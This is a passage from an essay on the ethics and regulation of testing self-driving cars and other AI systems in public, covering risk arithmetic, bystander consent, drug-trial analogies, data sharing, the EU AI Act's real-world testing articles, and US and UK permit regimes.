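which means that p must be above 5/6, or about 83%. A modest expected benefit needs a lot of confidence behind it when the possible harm is larger.

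Data on deaths cannot provide that confidence. By the formula that gave 11 billion miles for a car 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need about 50 billion miles to demonstrate a 10% improvement, which would take 250 years at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026. Kalra and Groves's model takes each car's safety as given. Their result is a good reason not to demand perfection from a car that has proved somewhat better than human drivers, but a much weaker reason to put an unproven car on the street.

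Still, no car can be shown to be safe without putting some people at risk, and a small trial captures much of the benefit at a fraction of the risk. If the country starts with 1% of that traffic, human drivers would kill two people a year there and the dangerous version of the car would kill three. A year's trial of the dangerous version would therefore cause one extra death on average, compared with 100 in a full release. The testers don't need to wait for deaths. The human benchmarks for Waymo's cities and the national death rate imply about 340 injury crashes for each death, so human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes a month in the trial and the dangerous cars about 86. That gap is nearly four times the usual random variation, so a regulator who checked the crash counts every month could probably stop the trial after the first month, when the expected number of extra deaths would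 be about one-twelfth.

The calculation assumes that injuries and deaths rise together, but a fault like the one in Tempe might kill people without causing many minor crashes first. It also applies only to risks that a company cannot remove in some other way. The lives that good self-driving cars may save in 2040 do not justify a danger that the company could have found in an afternoon of simulation, such as Waymo's backlog of requests during the power cut.

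### People who carry the risk and people who gain

Adding up the lives at stake ignores who bears the risk. Łuków (2022) argues in *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* that the knowledge researchers hope to gain is not enough to justify exposing people to risk. Researchers run a study because they do not yet know whether the benefit exists, and the people who take the risk often get none of it. Łuków is discussing volunteers, whom researchers at least invite, so the argument is stronger for bystanders, who are never asked.

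In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the principle that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. If this right were absolute, nobody could drive, cook on a gas stove or keep a dog, so Hansson allows one person to expose another to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

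Ordinary driving can roughly meet this standard. When I drive to work and you drive to the shops, we put each other at risk, but we both benefit from being able to drive. People who do not drive benefit less, though they still gain from ambulances, buses and deliveries.

Uber's tests in Tempe fit less well. The car that killed Herzberg was driving a fixed route without passengers, so its miles added to ordinary traffic instead of replacing any of it. Even if Uber's cars had been exactly as safe as human drivers, the fleet's 84,000 miles a week would have caused an average of one death about every 21 years. A driverless taxi that carries a passenger who would otherwise have driven adds no risk if it drives as safely as that passenger would have. So a car with the same crash rate can be fair to bystanders in regular service but need further justification when it is only being tested.

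Pedestrians may eventually gain a lot from self-driving cars. Waymo's cars injure far fewer of them than human drivers do, and people who walk everywhere benefit from that without paying for a ride. But the benefit comes years after the risk, possibly in another city, and depends on the company succeeding. Uber stopped developing its own self-driving cars when it sold the unit in 2020. Sidewalk delivery robots are a harder case because they serve the customers who order meals but get in the way of wheelchair users.

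A company can make the exchange fairer by testing where it intends to offer the service and spreading the routes so that one neighbourhood does not carry all the early risk. It can also promise to compensate injured bystanders without making them prove who was at fault. Shah and colleagues note that commentators on infection trials already recommend a compensation system for volunteers. Compensation does not make an unwilling person willing, but it moves part of the cost to the company that chose to take the risk.

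A weakness of Hansson's standard is that its result depends on how broadly one defines the system. A company can say that road transport as a whole benefits everyone and that its test is part of road transport, in which case almost any test would pass. The standard is more useful when applied to the particular test, by asking whether the people on the test route have reason to want it to happen.

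### Drug trials as a model

During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine developers had to test their vaccines for safety before releasing them widely, even though people were desperate for them. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) ask why companies may test driving software and social media algorithms on the public with far fewer protections, when these products can also injure people or damage their mental health.

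Drug developers test in the laboratory and on animals first, then on a few volunteers, then on larger groups. A road test can likewise start with a few cars at low speed. Patients in a trial also normally keep the standard of care, the best treatment already proven to work, unless the new one seems at least as good. Millar and Heppner count Volvo's emergency braking as the standard of care in Tempe, and Uber withheld it from everyone its cars met.

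Many drug trials also have stopping rules, thresholds fixed in advance at which the trial ends. A company testing self-driving cars could adopt a similar rule. In Waymo's cities, human drivers average 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the company could commit to stopping if its cars had eight such crashes within their first million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would reach eight by chance about 4% of the time. A fleet three times as dangerous would reach it about 88% of the time, but one twice as dangerous would do so only 48% of the time, so the rule would need further checks at two and five million miles to catch moderately dangerous fleets. The company should set the numbers before testing begins, because after an accident it is easy to find a reason to treat it as an exception.

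An independent committee usually monitors the data in a large drug trial, and a road test could have one too. On the morning after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's executives had to decide whether to ground their own fleet, with the company's future at stake. Outside experts with access to the video would have had less to lose in that decision.

Road tests differ from drug trials in several ways. A patient takes a dose that a doctor has chosen and can stop taking it, whereas exposure to a road test depends on who happens to be crossing the road. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but engineers may change driving software every few weeks. Most importantly, a drug mostly affects the person who takes it, who may hope to get better, while a road test also puts bystanders at risk.

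Infection trials like the proposed Zika study resemble road tests more closely, because a participant can harm someone outside the trial. Researchers protect outsiders by isolating volunteers until they are no longer contagious. The equivalent for a car is a closed track, which protects the public but cannot show how the car behaves around them. Where researchers do not isolate volunteers completely, *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* suggests monitoring the surrounding community for signs of spread. A company could likewise look for harm not recorded in its crash list by asking bus drivers, fire crews and disabled residents along the route what has changed since the cars arrived.

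### Van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments

Some of van de Poel's sixteen conditions concern containing risks and scaling up gradually, and others deal directly with consent. People should know about the experiment, democratically legitimate bodies should approve it, and those exposed should be able to influence how it runs and to withdraw from it, but van de Poel does not require each person's agreement. Vulnerable people should be left out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit from it. The remaining conditions include a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and a way to reverse harm or compensate for it.

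This is the most complete proposal, and it applies to sidewalk robots and chatbots as well as cars. Its main difficulty is its length, because hardly any test will satisfy all sixteen conditions and the list does not settle how much failing one of them matters. A company that scales up slowly but gives residents no say could claim to meet most of the conditions, and so could one that holds many public meetings but uses vehicles with poor brakes. Bystanders also cannot withdraw from a test on their own street unless the company changes its route.

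Terms such as "reasonably possible" require judgment, and a company that applies them alone will tend to find its own precautions reasonable. The conditions are most useful as questions that a permit authority asks a company before the test, with the answers published so that residents can dispute them.

### Millar and Heppner's three principles

Millar and Heppner ask for less, and their requirements are easier to check: informed consent, the standard of care, and reporting of adverse events. For consent, testers should at least tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.

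Companies can ask the users of their products for consent. Facebook could have asked for volunteers before it filtered emotional posts in users' news feeds, and Tesla can explain to its customers what supervising unfinished software involves. But Millar and Heppner also count the pedestrian in front of the Tesla as a test subject, and they do not explain how that person could opt out. Their first principle therefore does not solve the central problem of road tests.

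The standard of care does more for bystanders because it protects them whether or not anyone has asked for their consent. A second braking system can interfere with the first, which was a real problem at Uber but one that could be solved. It can also hide the first system's mistakes by stepping in too early, but engineers can record each intervention and simulate what would have happened without it. The principle is harder to apply once the safety driver is removed. If the standard of care on the road is an alert person with modern emergency brakes, a company should have to show that its car does at least as well before it removes that person.

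Millar and Heppner suggest that adverse event reports could trigger a halt when harms exceed an agreed threshold. They do not propose a number, and an industry that sets its own is likely to choose a lenient one. The definition of an adverse event also needs care, because one that includes only injuries would exclude the wheelchair user stranded in the road and the taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anybody.

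### Sharing the data with the public

Goedicke and colleagues propose that companies share data in exchange for using public streets. In normal driving, a company would share enough to show how its cars behave around other road users. When a safety driver had to take over, the company would add enough detail for others to test their own software in the same situation. Within one or two weeks of a collision, it would share as much as possible. An independent organisation would collect the data and control who could see what, as the non-profit company MITRE does for American aviation.

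The proposal addresses two of the Belmont principles. Authorities that receive the data can give properly informed approval on the public's behalf, which is the closest thing to consent possible on a public street. The public also benefits before the finished cars arrive. Łuków similarly argues that researchers may invite people to take risks for knowledge that society treats as a common good.

Companies could also reduce the public's total exposure to risk by sharing records of the dangerous scenes their cars meet. If ten companies each have to meet the same rare scene on the road before they learn to handle it, the public is exposed to the danger ten times. If the first company publishes the scene, the other nine can run it in simulation instead. The reduction is smaller than this example suggests, because each company's software has its own faults, and a scene that one car handles badly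 may cause no problem for another.

The quality of the data would have to be enforced. Goedicke and colleagues found that many of Waymo's reports to California about safety drivers taking over described an "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances". That description would not help another engineer reproduce the problem.

Companies would probably go to court to avoid sharing the data. They could argue that the data reveal customers' private journeys, as Uber did when Los Angeles demanded records of scooter trips. Goedicke and colleagues reply that companies can describe safety incidents without giving the start and end of a trip. A harder objection is that trade secrets count as property under the US Constitution, so the government might have to pay for taking them. Goedicke and colleagues think companies would lose this argument because they could still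 use the data after sharing them, had entered a heavily regulated industry, and would be disclosing the data to prevent harm. A federal court once struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies reveal their ingredients. Goedicke and colleagues consider that case different because the state otherwise let anyone sell cigarettes, whereas a company needs special permission to test a driverless car.

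Public testing also puts bystanders' privacy at risk. A full record of a collision shows the injured person and everyone standing nearby, none of whom agreed to appear in a database. Pedestrian counts and blurred faces can solve much of this problem in normal driving, but an engineer investigating why a car failed to recognise someone may need to see exactly what that person looked like.

Data sharing also does nothing for the first person a fault injures. Uber could have published all its recordings from Tempe, and other companies might have used them to save lives, but Herzberg would have gained nothing. Sharing data is a fair return for a risk that a company has already made as small as it can. A company that left the factory emergency braking switched off would not have done that, so sharing its data would not be enough.

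## What the law requires before a test in public

Some governments have written parts of these ethical proposals into law. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets conditions for public trials of many kinds of AI, including recruitment software and medical devices. American states and the United Kingdom have rules mainly for driverless vehicles.

The AI Act exempts most research and testing that takes place before a system goes on sale. According to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as a temporary test that a company runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data and check its system against the Act's requirements.

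Detailed rules apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Articles 60 and 61 govern tests of such systems outside a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which officials supervise and advise a company while it develops a system. (It shares only its name with the sealed computing environments in which developers run AI models.)

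### The conditions in Article 60

A company must first write a testing plan. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, which reproduces the amended law, the plan describes the test's objectives, methods, location, population, duration, monitoring and conduct. The law's definition of the plan doesn't list criteria for failure, although Yeung and Li consider it essential to define success in advance.

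The company submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. If an authority has too few staff to examine every plan in time, some trials could begin without anyone outside the company having read the plan. Understaffing is a realistic worry. The EU recently postponed other parts of the Act, partly because countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

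The company must also register the test in an EU database, which helps officials keep track of tests. Under Article 71, however, only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public, so a resident who wonders about a camera on their street may find no record of it. Tests for policing, migration and border control go into a separate secure section of the database.

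A test may last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six without a new approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Article 60 sets no limit on the size of a test, so unless the test plan prevents it, a fleet could grow from ten vehicles to 100 and expose ten times as many people within the same six months.

During the test, qualified people with enough training, capacity and authority must oversee the system effectively. A strict regulator could use this condition to demand shorter shifts and attention monitoring for safety drivers. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Reversal is possible when a college's software rejects an applicant, because the college can reconsider, but not after a collision.

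If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and immediately reduce the danger. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. Article 73 allows up to 15 days for most reports and 10 days after a death. Authorities can inspect a test without warning, and Article 76 lets them change, suspend or stop it, including after a tip from someone outside the company.

The company is liable for damage under existing EU and national law. Article 60 does not create a new right to compensation, so an injured person may still have to prove fault where national law requires it. The company must tell the authority how the test ended, but Article 60 does not require it to publish the results.

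### Consent and the exception for the police

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* sets out what a company must tell the test's "subjects" before they agree to take part. They must learn the test's nature and purpose, its conditions, how long they will participate, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They also receive contact details and the test's registration number. The company must date and document their consent and give them a copy.

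Subjects can refuse to take part. They can also withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage, and can ask the company to delete their data. But the article requires the company to explain only the "possible inconvenience" of taking part and does not expressly mention risk of injury, which someone who agrees to ride in an experimental car surely needs to know about.

The European Commission's *Recital 141* explains that consent to a test is separate from consent to the use of personal data. A company with permission to test a camera system may therefore still be breaking data protection law.

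As an exception, the police do not need consent if asking for it would prevent the test. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the police must delete the subjects' personal data afterwards.

The London trials took place outside the EU and before the Act, but they show how narrow this exception is. A wrongful stop is clearly a negative effect, and the arrest of a correctly recognised suspect is one too if the exception is read literally. A police force could use the exception for a trial like Berlin's, where officers did not act on the matches, but could hardly use it for a trial with a real watchlist. Article 5 of the Act also prohibits most police use of live facial recognition in public places, and Article 60 does not lift that ban.

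### Article 60a and products under separate laws

Until July 2026, Article 60 covered only the sensitive uses on the Act's list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to products such as medical devices. The regulation also added Article 60a for products that fall mainly under other EU laws, including cars, motorcycles, farm vehicles, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft. It moved machinery into this group too, so Article 60a would probably cover a sidewalk delivery robot.

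Each member state can decide whether to allow tests under Article 60a. If it does, it must adopt a framework of rules and notify the Commission before using it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act*, the framework must take conditions from Article 60, including its time limit and its rules on consent, qualified oversight, incident reports and liability.

Article 60a doesn't carry over three conditions: approval by the market surveillance authority with its 30-day deadline, registration of the test, and the requirement that outputs be reversible. The company and the responsible authority must still agree on a plan, so the authority's silence should not be enough. Leaving out reversibility makes sense for a car, and a national framework could easily restore registration.

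Once a country has a framework, its authorities must cooperate and remove practical obstacles to testing, including any that hinder the use of public infrastructure. The tests must comply with the separate product laws, but those laws may not block a test that Article 60a is meant to allow. The article does not require consultation with people who live on the test route, although the framework must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

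The Commission proposed the wider testing rules in November 2025. According to a Council of the EU document, they will benefit important European industries, such as carmaking. The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026) reports that 22 countries had signed a declaration of intent on large cross-border test areas for autonomous vehicles by September. This declaration does not authorise any particular test.

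Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for the new testing provisions. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the main requirements for high-risk systems start later, on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

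Until December 2027, a company can put recruitment software on the market without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, but a public test under Article 60 needs a plan, approval and consent. This gives companies an incentive to call a trial a product, which could let them avoid the testing rules as long as they comply with other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

The Commission is also supposed to specify in detail what a testing plan must contain, but it does not appear to have done so yet. In November 2026 it adopted detailed rules for regulatory sandboxes, which Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) summarises. For tests outside these sandboxes, companies and authorities have only the broad definition of a plan to follow.

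### Whether a passer-by is a "subject"

The AI Act defines a subject as a person "who participates in testing in real-world conditions". Someone who signs up to try a medical chatbot clearly participates, but it is less clear whether a pedestrian who walks past a test car does.

The police exception protects subjects whom nobody has asked for consent, which suggests that a person can participate in a test without agreeing to it. The Commission's recital also justifies the safeguards by citing a test's possible consequences for "individuals", a word that includes passers-by.

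The consent rules, however, suggest that pedestrians are not subjects. A company cannot tell everyone on a street how long they will take part, or give each of them a dated document. If every pedestrian were a subject, hardly any road test would be lawful. Yet Article 60a, which applies the consent requirement to cars, is meant to make such tests possible.

"Subjects" could be defined more narrowly as people the system is meant to assess or make decisions about. A person whose face the police scan would then be a subject, but a pedestrian near a delivery robot would not. This definition fits the police exception and still allows road tests. The boundary is unclear, though, because a robot's software also predicts where each pedestrian will go. The rules have applied only since August 2026, and their wording does not settle who counts as a subject.

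If passers-by are not subjects, they lose several protections:

| Protection | Person who signed up | Passer-by who is not a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The company must obtain it | None needed |
| Withdrawal | At any time, without a reason | Only by avoiding the area |
| Deletion of data | On request | Only under general data protection law |
| Extra protection because of age or disability | Required | Only through general duties to keep the test safe |
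| Incident reports | Serious harm counts | Serious harm counts |
| Compensation | Under existing liability law | Under existing liability law |

The fourth row is the most troubling. A company may be unable to ask everyone on a street for consent, but it can still protect wheelchair users who have not signed a consent form. The law could extend that protection to everyone a test may affect and still leave road tests practical.

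### An imagined robot trial under the EU rules

Suppose a company wants to test 30 delivery robots in a European city for six months. It recruits 400 customers, including a few wheelchair users. Each robot meets 200 pedestrians a day, so over 180 days there are

30 × 200 × 180 = 1,080,000

encounters with people on the sidewalk, nearly all of whom have not signed up.

The company must first find out whether its robot is high-risk. That depends on whether the AI is a safety component or the robot itself counts as the AI product, and on whether machinery law requires an outside body to assess the robot. If the robot is not high-risk, Article 60a does not apply, even if the robots might block ramps. If it is high-risk but the country has not adopted a framework, the company cannot test under Article 60a and must rely on other national law.

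If the robot qualifies and there is a framework, the company has to agree on a testing plan with the authority, which could reject a trial with no clear purpose or no qualified staff to watch the robots. An official who knew about Ackerman's experience in Pittsburgh could ask where the robots would wait at crossings, but the article doesn't specifically require this question. A detailed definition of the testing plan would help.

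The 400 customers receive an explanation and can withdraw. The wheelchair users among them must also receive suitable protection. If passers-by don't count as subjects of the test, a wheelchair user who meets the same robot on the ramp has no right to an explanation or to withdraw, although the authority must still ensure a high level of safety.

Now suppose one encounter in 50,000 leaves someone stuck in the road, and one in 20 of these people is seriously injured. The trial would strand about 22 people and seriously injure one. The company would have to report the injury and, unless it could quickly reduce the danger, suspend the trial. The other 21 cases would probably not count as serious incidents, so the authority might hear about the ramps only after the injury, even though the earlier cases had revealed the problem.

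A person who gets stuck could complain to the authority, but only if they know that a test is taking place and who runs it. Article 60a doesn't require registration, so the national framework would have to provide for a public list or clear labels. It could also require the company to report blocked ramps. Protection for people on the sidewalk therefore depends heavily on what each country adds to the minimum requirements.

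### Permits in Arizona, California and the United Kingdom

Rules for driverless vehicles vary as much within the United States as they do between countries. Arizona replaced its executive orders with a law in 2021, and California's current system dates from 2026. In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created permits for passenger services, and in June 2025 the government said it would bring their introduction forward to spring 2026. Ordinary traffic law and a voluntary code of practice apply to UK tests with a safety driver.

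| | Arizona | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The state receives documents before driverless operation but does not approve a test plan; paid rides need a permit | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV); paid rides also need approval from the utilities commission | Nobody for a test with a safety driver; the national government for a passenger service under the new permits |
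| Evidence | The company's statement that the car meets legal requirements, and a plan for police and emergency crews | A safety case, and at least 50,000 test miles per phase for a light vehicle | A safety case under the voluntary code; the government decides what permit applicants must show |
| Safety driver | Not required once the company has filed the documents | Required in the first phase | Required in the car or remotely for ordinary tests; a permit can cover a service without one |
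| Reports | Ordinary crash reports | Crashes and failures of the driving system | Permit holders publish reports, including on how they serve older and disabled passengers |
| Who can stop it | The state, as it did with Uber in 2018 | The DMV, which can also restrict the fleet | The government, by suspending or withdrawing a permit |

In both American states, companies must also send federal regulators crash reports under the 2021 order.

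Arizona lets companies start quickly but learns little about their safeguards beforehand. A statement that a car can obey traffic law would not have revealed that Uber seldom checked the recordings of its drivers. California asks for much more and approves testing in stages, so it can refuse a company the next stage if the previous one goes badly. It still depends on companies to provide honest information, as the DMV found before it suspended Cruise.

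The British permits give local authorities more influence. The local taxi licensing authority must consent to a service resembling a taxi, and the government must consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect. San Francisco's fire department had no comparable role when California let driverless taxi services expand there. A city that can refuse might block a useful service for a poor reason, but it can also insist that a company solve problems at fire scenes before adding cars.

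The Automated Vehicles Act also requires the cars that the government will eventually authorise for general use to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Waymo's comparison with average drivers does not by itself show that its cars meet this demanding standard.

None of the three systems asks for the consent of people on the street, so public authorities decide for them.

### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

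After the Tempe crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted governments to examine a company's safety precautions before it tested cars on public roads. Seven years later, the United States mostly requires companies to report crashes instead.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) kept safety self-assessments voluntary. In January 2025 it proposed a national programme with independent assessments of automated vehicles, which would also be voluntary. Its crash reporting order is compulsory and has given the public valuable information, but NHTSA would not have learned from it before the Tempe crash that Uber had taken the second person out of its cars.

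Arizona's 2021 law did not adopt the permit system that the NTSB had recommended. A company must file documents before it runs cars without a driver, but Uber could still start a supervised test there without having experts examine its plan for keeping safety drivers attentive.

The NTSB had asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to require testing permits. The association's guidelines recommend permits, but states do not have to follow them. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, long before it expected to finish the safety management system the NTSB wanted.

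California's safety case comes closest to the review the NTSB wanted. But a strict system in one state does not protect people in a neighboring state that lacks one, as Uber's move to Arizona showed.

### Whether approval is worth the delay

To get approval, a company must explain its safeguards to someone who does not profit from the test. An outside expert could have asked Uber why one person in each car was enough and how often anyone reviewed the recordings. The authority can also judge the test against the company's plan and withdraw approval if the company breaks its promises.

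Requiring approval before a public test can cause delay without improving safety. Officials may know less about a new system than its engineers do, and a company can write an excellent plan and not follow it. Cruise had every permit it needed when one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the EU's regulatory sandboxes as potentially complex and challenging for companies, and the burden is likely to be heaviest for small ones. If they give up or move to a place with fewer rules, the public may lose a useful product without becoming any safer.

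The cost of delay can be large. In the earlier invented country, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 20 lives a year, so delaying their general use by a month costs about 1.7 lives. Suppose there is a five in six chance that the cars are that good, and a one in six chance that they are 50% more dangerous than human drivers. The expected cost of the delay is

5/6 × 1.7 ≈ 1.4 lives.

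A year-long trial on 1% of the traffic would cause one extra death on average if the cars were dangerous. Even a perfect review could therefore save only about 1/6 of a life during the trial, much less than would be lost because of the delay.

But a month spent on approval need not delay general use by a month. A company can submit its plan while it is still testing on a closed track. Approval can also give the authority the data and power to keep dangerous cars from reaching general use, where they would kill 100 more people a year than human drivers. If it has even a one in ten chance of preventing a year of such use, the expected benefit is

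1/6 × 100 × 0.1 ≈ 1.7 lives,

slightly more than the cost of the delay. These numbers are invented, and they count only deaths, but they suggest that an authority's power to monitor and stop a programme can matter more than its first decision about a small trial.

An authority could quickly approve a small, slow test with good safeguards, then require new evidence before the company removes a safety driver, raises the speed limit or enlarges the fleet. It should also make companies share what they learn more widely, because Article 60 requires them to report the final outcome only to the authority.
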